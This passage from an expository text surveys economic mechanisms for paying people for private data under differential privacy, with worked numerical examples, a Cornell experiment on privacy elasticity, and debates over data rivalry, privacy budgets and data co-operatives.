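*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) extends the method to regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on others. For example, a researcher might record people's age and blood pressure in a clinic and ask how much they drink, so that participants can lie only about their drinking. For each participant, the researcher compares two predictions of the answer someone with her measurements would give, one based on other people's data and one implied by her own report. The researcher pays her more the closer the two predictions are.

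Without privacy, honesty is an exact equilibrium, because ordinary regression estimates are right on average. But a single unusual person can move these estimates by an unlimited amount, so no fixed amount of noise can hide her. Cummings and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which limits each person's influence by pulling the estimates towards zero. With one characteristic x, ridge regression divides by γ + Σx² instead of Σx². If Σx² is 900 and γ is 100, the estimate is 10% too small on average, and a participant does best by adjusting her answer to match. Cummings and colleagues let γ grow more slowly than the population, so that the distortion disappears in large samples. The researcher also splits people at random into two groups and pays each group according to the noisy estimate from the other.

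At one permitted setting, with n people, the bounds on the squared error and on the total payments both shrink as n^(−1/4), so 10,000 times as many people make both bounds ten times smaller. Without privacy, the squared error falls as 1/n. Honesty is also only approximately optimal. The bound on what a person could gain by lying shrinks at the same rate as the bound on her payment, n^(−5/4) at this setting, so the possible gain is tiny in dollars, but the theorem doesn't show that it is small compared with the payment.

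More recent work drops the assumption that the surveyor knows people's beliefs. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider participants who each submit a dataset and might pad it with invented records. To score a participant, one of their mechanisms picks a random record from the other participants' data and finds what share of their remaining data lies below it. It finds the corresponding share for her own submission, combined with some of the others' data, and penalises her by the square of the difference. The most she can gain by lying shrinks as the amount of data grows. For text and images, a neural network first converts each record into a list of numbers.

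In one test, a participant with 500 genuine questions about articles added 500 sentences written by a language model. Her average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Clinton and colleagues also reward people for submitting more genuine data, which is unnecessary when each person has only a single yes or no to report. But their mechanism doesn't protect privacy, so it doesn't replace the 2014 one for sensitive questions.

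### When privacy depends on who else joins

In the mechanisms so far, the buyer chooses ε and pays people to accept it. Ghosh and Ligett's *Privacy and coordination* (2013) studies a survey with no payments, in which people's privacy depends on how many others take part. The analyst wants an average of numbers between 0 and 1 and announces in advance that she will add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. If n people join, each can change the average by at most 1/n, so each gets a privacy parameter of ε/n. A person joins if she expects ε/n to be low enough for her.

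Suppose there are 1,000 people and the noise has a scale of 0.05, so that ε is 20. Half the people will accept a parameter of up to 0.05, and the other half only up to 0.03. If everyone joins, the parameter is 0.02, which everyone accepts. If only the first half joins, it is 0.04, which is too high for the others, so they stay out. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the analyst doubles the noise, the parameter is 0.02 even when only the first half joins, so the others will want to join too. More noise can therefore produce a larger sample, and sometimes a better estimate.

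Ghosh and Ligett analyse a continuous range of requirements, where each person knows only her own requirement and the overall distribution. Adding noise never reduces participation in the equilibrium with the most participants, which approaches full participation as the population grows. Extra noise does reduce participation in some other equilibria, but those are unstable, meaning that people who kept revising their decisions would move away from them.

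People decide whether to take part based on the privacy they expect, so they can end up with less than they require. In one case where requirements are evenly spread, this happens to the most cautious participant about 1.75% of the time, even in very large populations. The model also assumes that people's requirements are unrelated to their data, which rules out selection bias.

Other people's choices can also affect a user's privacy through the market for data. *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (Sen, Wang and Ziani, 2024) models a platform that sells its users' records, where each user's privacy cost is proportional to the number of buyers who get her record. If ten buyers each have $100 to spend and a record costs $1, they buy 1,000 records in total. Each record then goes to five buyers on average if there are 200 users, and to one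 if there are 1,000. Doubling the price halves these averages. Most earlier models use a fixed privacy cost per person, which would miss the effects of both price and the number of users.

In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) model people who choose whether to join a group that pools data and how much noise to add to their own. Each person considers her own privacy but ignores how much her noise reduces accuracy for the rest of the group, so people add too much noise, and groups either stay small or produce poor estimates. If a central designer sets one noise level for everyone and people choose only whether to join, welfare and accuracy come within a constant factor of the best possible. Ligett and Roth's surveyor and Ghosh and Ligett's analyst already set the noise this way.

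## What a price for data should cover

In most of the surveys described so far, the buyer wants a single statistic, offers everyone the same privacy parameter and represents each person's privacy cost as a single number. Real costs may be less regular. Someone might give a vague answer for almost nothing but want $1,000 for an exact one.

### A menu of accuracy levels

In *Accuracy for Sale*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2014) let each provider offer an estimate at several levels of variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. A provider could be a university that can interview more or fewer students, or one person who can add more or less noise to her own answer. Each provider states a cost for every level, and the costs don't have to follow a formula such as vε. The buyer takes one estimate from every provider and looks for the cheapest combination that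 meets an accuracy target.

To combine the estimates, the buyer weights each one by 1/V, where V is its variance. The combined variance is then

1 / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂ + … + 1/Vₙ),

so each estimate contributes 1/V towards the target. Suppose three universities can each estimate the share of students who smoke with a variance of 4 (accurate) or 8 (rough), in squared percentage points. The buyer wants a combined variance of 2, so the contributions must add up to 1/2. One accurate estimate and two rough ones are enough, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

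| University | Cost of a rough estimate | Cost of an accurate estimate | Buyer takes | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $160 | Accurate | $250 | $90 |
| B | $120 | $220 | Rough | $150 | $30 |
| C | $90 | $240 | Rough | $100 | $10 |

A can improve its estimate for the least money, so the buyer takes the accurate one from A. Each university receives what the others would have to spend to meet the target without it, minus what those others spend under the chosen plan. Without A, B and C would both have to provide accurate estimates, at a total cost of $460. Under the plan they spend $210, so A receives $250. Economists call this the VCG rule, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

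The rule makes honesty the best choice because a university can change its payment only by changing the plan. If A claims that an accurate estimate costs $210, the buyer gets the accurate estimate from B instead and pays A $150 for a rough one, so A's gain falls from $90 to $50.

However, the payments don't always cover the costs. Suppose there are only two universities, a rough estimate costs each of them $99 and an accurate one $100, and the target is a variance of 4. The buyer takes two rough estimates. If one university were absent, the other could meet the target for $1 more, so each receives $1 and loses $98. Cummings and colleagues fix this by paying every provider an additional fixed sum, which must be at least the highest of the providers' minimum costs ($99 here). This could be expensive in a survey of individuals. If the most cautious of 1,000 people wants $500 for even the noisiest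 use of her data, the fixed payments alone come to $500,000. If there is no limit on what people might want, no fixed sum is sure to be enough.

The method can also miss the target slightly, because the cheapest solution may assign one provider a lottery between two levels. The variance is at most 10% too high if there are at least 11(r − 1) providers, where r is the ratio of the highest to the lowest variance on the menu. The universities have a ratio of 2, so 11 of them would be enough. The ratio can be much larger when the menu offers privacy levels. If 30% of a population has a condition, one person's yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.21, and Laplace noise adds 2/ε². The total is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.1, a ratio of about 90, so the guarantee needs nearly 1,000 people.

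These numbers also change what the buyer wants. Under the formula vε, a person's data costs ten times as much at ε = 1 as at ε = 0.1 but contributes 90 times as much, so a buyer would try to get accurate answers from a few people with low costs. Ghosh and Roth's buyer instead buys a little privacy from nearly everyone, because that buyer sees the exact answers and adds noise only once, to the total.

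Cummings and colleagues assume that providers cannot falsify their data and that providers' costs are unrelated to their data. They make the second assumption because of the impossibility theorem, so the menu doesn't solve the problem of prices that reveal private information. The menu also requires people to price each of several privacy levels, which they can do only if the difference between the levels matters to them.

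### Do people respond to ε?

In *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior* (2022), Dekel, Cummings and colleagues tested whether people act differently when their privacy changes by a measured amount. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, so measuring a privacy elasticity requires a unit of privacy in which a 1% change is meaningful.

Ligett and her co-authors measure privacy with e^ε, the largest factor by which a person's actions can raise the chance of a bad outcome, as in the earlier insurance example. The privacy elasticity of a behaviour y is the change in log y divided by the change in ε, because log e^ε equals ε. Since a higher e^ε means less privacy, this is strictly an elasticity with respect to privacy loss.

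The experiment took place at Cornell University in February 2019, with 328 participants in 41 groups of eight. In each of seven rounds, participants divided $10 between themselves and their group. Every dollar given to the group returned 30 cents to the giver and paid either 30 or 50 cents to each of the other seven members. Giving a dollar therefore cost the giver 70 cents and produced $2.10 or $3.50 for the others, or 33 or 20 cents for each dollar the others received.

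At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and announced an amount for each participant, who stood up and faced the group. With probability p, a random whole number from 0 to 10 replaced the true amount. If p is 0.5, the true amount is announced with probability 6/11 and each other amount with probability 1/22. The true amount is therefore 12 times as likely as any other, so e^ε = 12 and ε is about 2.5. Each of the seven rounds used a different value of p, from fully private to fully public. The experimenters paid participants in sealed envelopes according to their true contributions, so the noise affected only their reputations.

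People gave 30.9% of their money when the announcement was pure noise, 44.5% at ε = 5.3, and 46.9% when it was always true. Between the first two conditions, e^ε rises from 1 to 210 and contributions rise by 44%. The elasticity is therefore 0.07 (standard error 0.01), so a 1% increase in e^ε goes with a 0.07% increase in giving. The estimate was similar in the first round, at 0.06 (0.03), when participants didn't yet know that the privacy level would change, so they were not just reacting to the contrast between rounds.

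The price elasticity was −0.23 (0.07), so a 1% higher price of giving reduced contributions by 0.23%. This estimate is less secure than the privacy estimate because everyone in a session faced the same price. Regressions that allow for similarities within sessions give −0.18 to −0.21 with a standard error of 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The privacy estimate stays at 0.07 (0.01) under the same adjustment.

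The experiment supports the assumption that people respond to intermediate levels of privacy, at least when someone explains them carefully. Participants practised the announcements and answered 85% of the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt. But they saw the odds of a true announcement rather than ε, which the researchers calculated from those odds. The results are also too imprecise to show whether each additional unit of ε has the same effect. The difference in giving between ε = 5.3 and no privacy was not statistically significant.

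The elasticity is not a price for personal data either, because the price in the experiment was the cost of helping others, and nobody could sell privacy or pay for more of it. The result shows how much more generous people are when others may find out what they gave. To estimate v, a researcher would have to offer people money to accept a higher ε and see who agreed.

*Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026), a later book chapter, reports the same estimates and responds to an objection from V. Joseph Hotz and seven co-authors. Hotz's group argues that people may care about the absolute increase in risk. Doubling a 1% risk adds one percentage point and doubling a 20% risk adds 20, but e^ε is the same in both cases. Dekel and colleagues reply that statistical agencies and companies already use this measure, so knowing how people respond to it is useful. They add that experiments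 with known starting risks could help settle the dispute.

Outside the laboratory, most people don't know what level of privacy they have, and the 2022 paper shows why this matters. It describes a manufacturer that wants to estimate how many of its devices have a defect. Each participating device reports its true status with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite status otherwise. With N participants, the variance of the estimate is

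e^ε / (N(e^ε − 1)²).

Less privacy makes each report more informative but may reduce N. If the elasticity of participation is −2, the firm gets the most accurate estimate with e^ε = 3, which makes three quarters of the reports true. If the elasticity is between −1 and zero, it gets the most accurate estimate by offering no privacy. So a firm that cares only about accuracy won't protect people who don't react to ε unless something else, such as a law, makes it do so.

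### Each use spends some privacy

The protection also weakens as companies collect data repeatedly. Dekel and colleagues describe how Apple has collected information about the kinds of health data its users record, with ε = 2 per day. The daily parameters add up, so after three days the total is ε = 6, a weaker guarantee than the one at ε = 5.3 in the experiment.

Ligett took up this problem with the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in *On the Rival Nature of Data* (2025). A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. Economists usually describe data as non-rival, with good reason. A bus company can plan its routes with a town's location records while an epidemiologist uses them to study an outbreak, and neither leaves the other with a worse copy. Sharing data widely can therefore bring large benefits, and a firm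 that hoards it to keep competitors out can do harm. Some economists conclude that people should own their data so they can sell it to many firms.

In *On the Rival Nature of Data Use in the Context of Privacy*, Gordon-Tapiero, Saad and colleagues distinguish data from its use, by which they mean any release of information based on the data. They accept that data itself can be non-rival, but argue that regulators should always treat its use as rival where privacy is at stake, because every release reveals something about the people in the data.

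Two releases that are harmless on their own can together expose someone. If a firm reports that 12 of its 80 employees take a certain drug, and after one of them leaves it reports 11 of 79, anyone who knows who left can infer that this person takes it. Adding noise to the counts only delays such exposure. A count published at ε = 0.1 has noise with a standard deviation of about 14. If 10,000 analysts each receive the count with fresh noise and average their results, the error shrinks to about 0.14, and they can round to the exact number. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, which implies that no privacy technique can prevent an eventual breach if use of the data is unlimited.

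Suppose a regulator caps the total ε at 1. Each additional analyst who shares that budget leaves less accuracy for the others. A single analyst who uses all of it gets a count with noise of about 1.4. If ten analysts share it equally for separate counts, each gets noise of about 14, and with a hundred analysts it is about 141.

Data is rival only when total privacy loss is capped. Without a cap, the hundredth analyst gets as good an answer as the first, and the people in the data bear the privacy loss. Even with a cap, a statistic already released with noise is non-rival, because others can reuse it without further privacy loss. For example, ten analysts who want the same count can share one release with noise of 1.4. Wide sharing is therefore still beneficial when many people need the same answers, and the conflict arises when they have different questions.

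In *Navigating the Data Use & Privacy Tradeoff*, Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and colleagues (2026) propose that appointed data curators keep a shared privacy budget, divide it among users and enforce the limits. Regulators would also restrict access, accept less accurate results and favour analyses that use little of the budget. A curator could use part of the budget to create synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in the real ones. Researchers could reuse these freely if the curator generated them with a mathematical privacy guarantee, although the same law would prevent any such dataset from answering every question accurately.

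The proposal would change the usual unit of regulation. American rules allow for the possibility that separate releases add up to a disclosure, but each dataset is generally assessed at release. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues find that European and American data protection laws also rely largely on individual control, which does little to track a total across many users.

The budget would be hard to enforce because data is easy to copy, which is also what makes it non-rival. A curator can count the uses of data that stays under its control, but a company with its own copy can analyse it without telling anyone.

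### What one person's price leaves out

If the privacy losses from separate uses of a person's data add up, the right price for one use depends on the others. Ghosh and Roth's upper bound on the harm from a use is (e^ε − 1)·v, which is $5.26 when v = $50 and ε = 0.1. Ten buyers paying that amount would pay $52.59 in total, but their combined use, at ε = 1, could cost the person up to $85.91. The tenth use alone raises the bound by $12.93. The simpler formula vε doesn't show this effect, because it gives $5 for each use and $50 for all ten.

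If a person's total privacy loss is capped, the price should also reflect what she could have earned by selling that part of her privacy budget to someone else. If she sells the last of it to an advertiser for $5, she can't later sell it to a medical researcher who would have paid $20. To set a sensible price herself, she would have to know every past use of her data and guess the future ones.

One person's sale can also reveal information about someone else. If two sisters share a gene and one sells her genetic data at ε = 0.1, the buyer may learn as much about the other sister's gene as about the seller's, though the other sister has no say in the sale and isn't paid. As in the earlier smoking study, this isn't a privacy loss for her under the definition of differential privacy.

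When one person's data reveals information about another, prices can fall far below the harm. Suppose one sister would lose $50 if a company learnt everything about her, and the other would lose $100. Each sister's data reveals 80% of what there is to know about the other. If each expects the other to sell, she has only 20% left to protect, so they accept $10 and $20. The company pays $30 for data, and the sisters suffer $150 of harm. If the data is worth $100 to the company, it gains $70 and the sisters end up $120 worse off, for a net loss of $50.

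The sisters would do better if they both refused to sell. But the company could offer the first sister slightly more than $50, and once she had sold her data, the second would accept $20. The company would still make a profit of nearly $30. An agreement to refuse therefore helps only if it is binding.

### Selling together, or not at all

A data co-operative is one way to make such an agreement, since its members decide together who may use their data and on what terms. Ligett discussed these organisations with Nissim and the data governance researcher Anouk Ruhaak on a 2020 panel, *Data Cooperatives in the Real World*. In the project description *Data Co-ops*, Ligett, Nissim and Gordon-Tapiero write that current practice denies people "fair compensation" for what they contribute to the information economy.

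They also list harms other than low pay, including discrimination, political manipulation and people's reluctance to speak freely. A higher price wouldn't prevent these, because they depend on what a company does with the data. In *We Need to Focus on How Our Data Is Used* (2023), Ligett and Nissim call for attention to how data is used as well as how it is shared.

A co-operative that controlled its members' data could do some of a curator's work, such as tracking the total privacy loss across sales and refusing buyers on everyone's behalf. It would still have to decide how to pay members whose privacy costs differ, and asking about those costs could again reveal their secrets. It also couldn't protect people outside it. If one sister joins and the other doesn't, the co-operative's sales can still reveal information about the second sister's genes.

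*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) takes this objection further. It argues that data describes relations between people, so individual rights cannot address its effects on whole populations, and it calls for public and democratic control. On this view, even a large co-operative may be too narrow, because it represents only its members and their data affects other people too.

Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, object to treating data as a commodity. They regard personal data as an extension of the person, which the law should protect in substance as a human right. They also doubt that consent can justify a sale when people can't foresee what a company will later infer from their data. For some uses, including certain automated decisions with serious consequences, they would not accept consent at all. They acknowledge that data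 has become an input to production, so the question of who receives the proceeds remains.

Their argument is strongest against the sale of detailed records that companies use to profile people. It is weaker against a survey like Ligett and Roth's, in which a person sells a small, limited influence on a published statistic. Banning payment also wouldn't necessarily make people better off. If companies could still collect the same data, people would lose the money and gain no privacy. The case for a ban is therefore stronger if the ban covers the harmful use of data as well as its sale.
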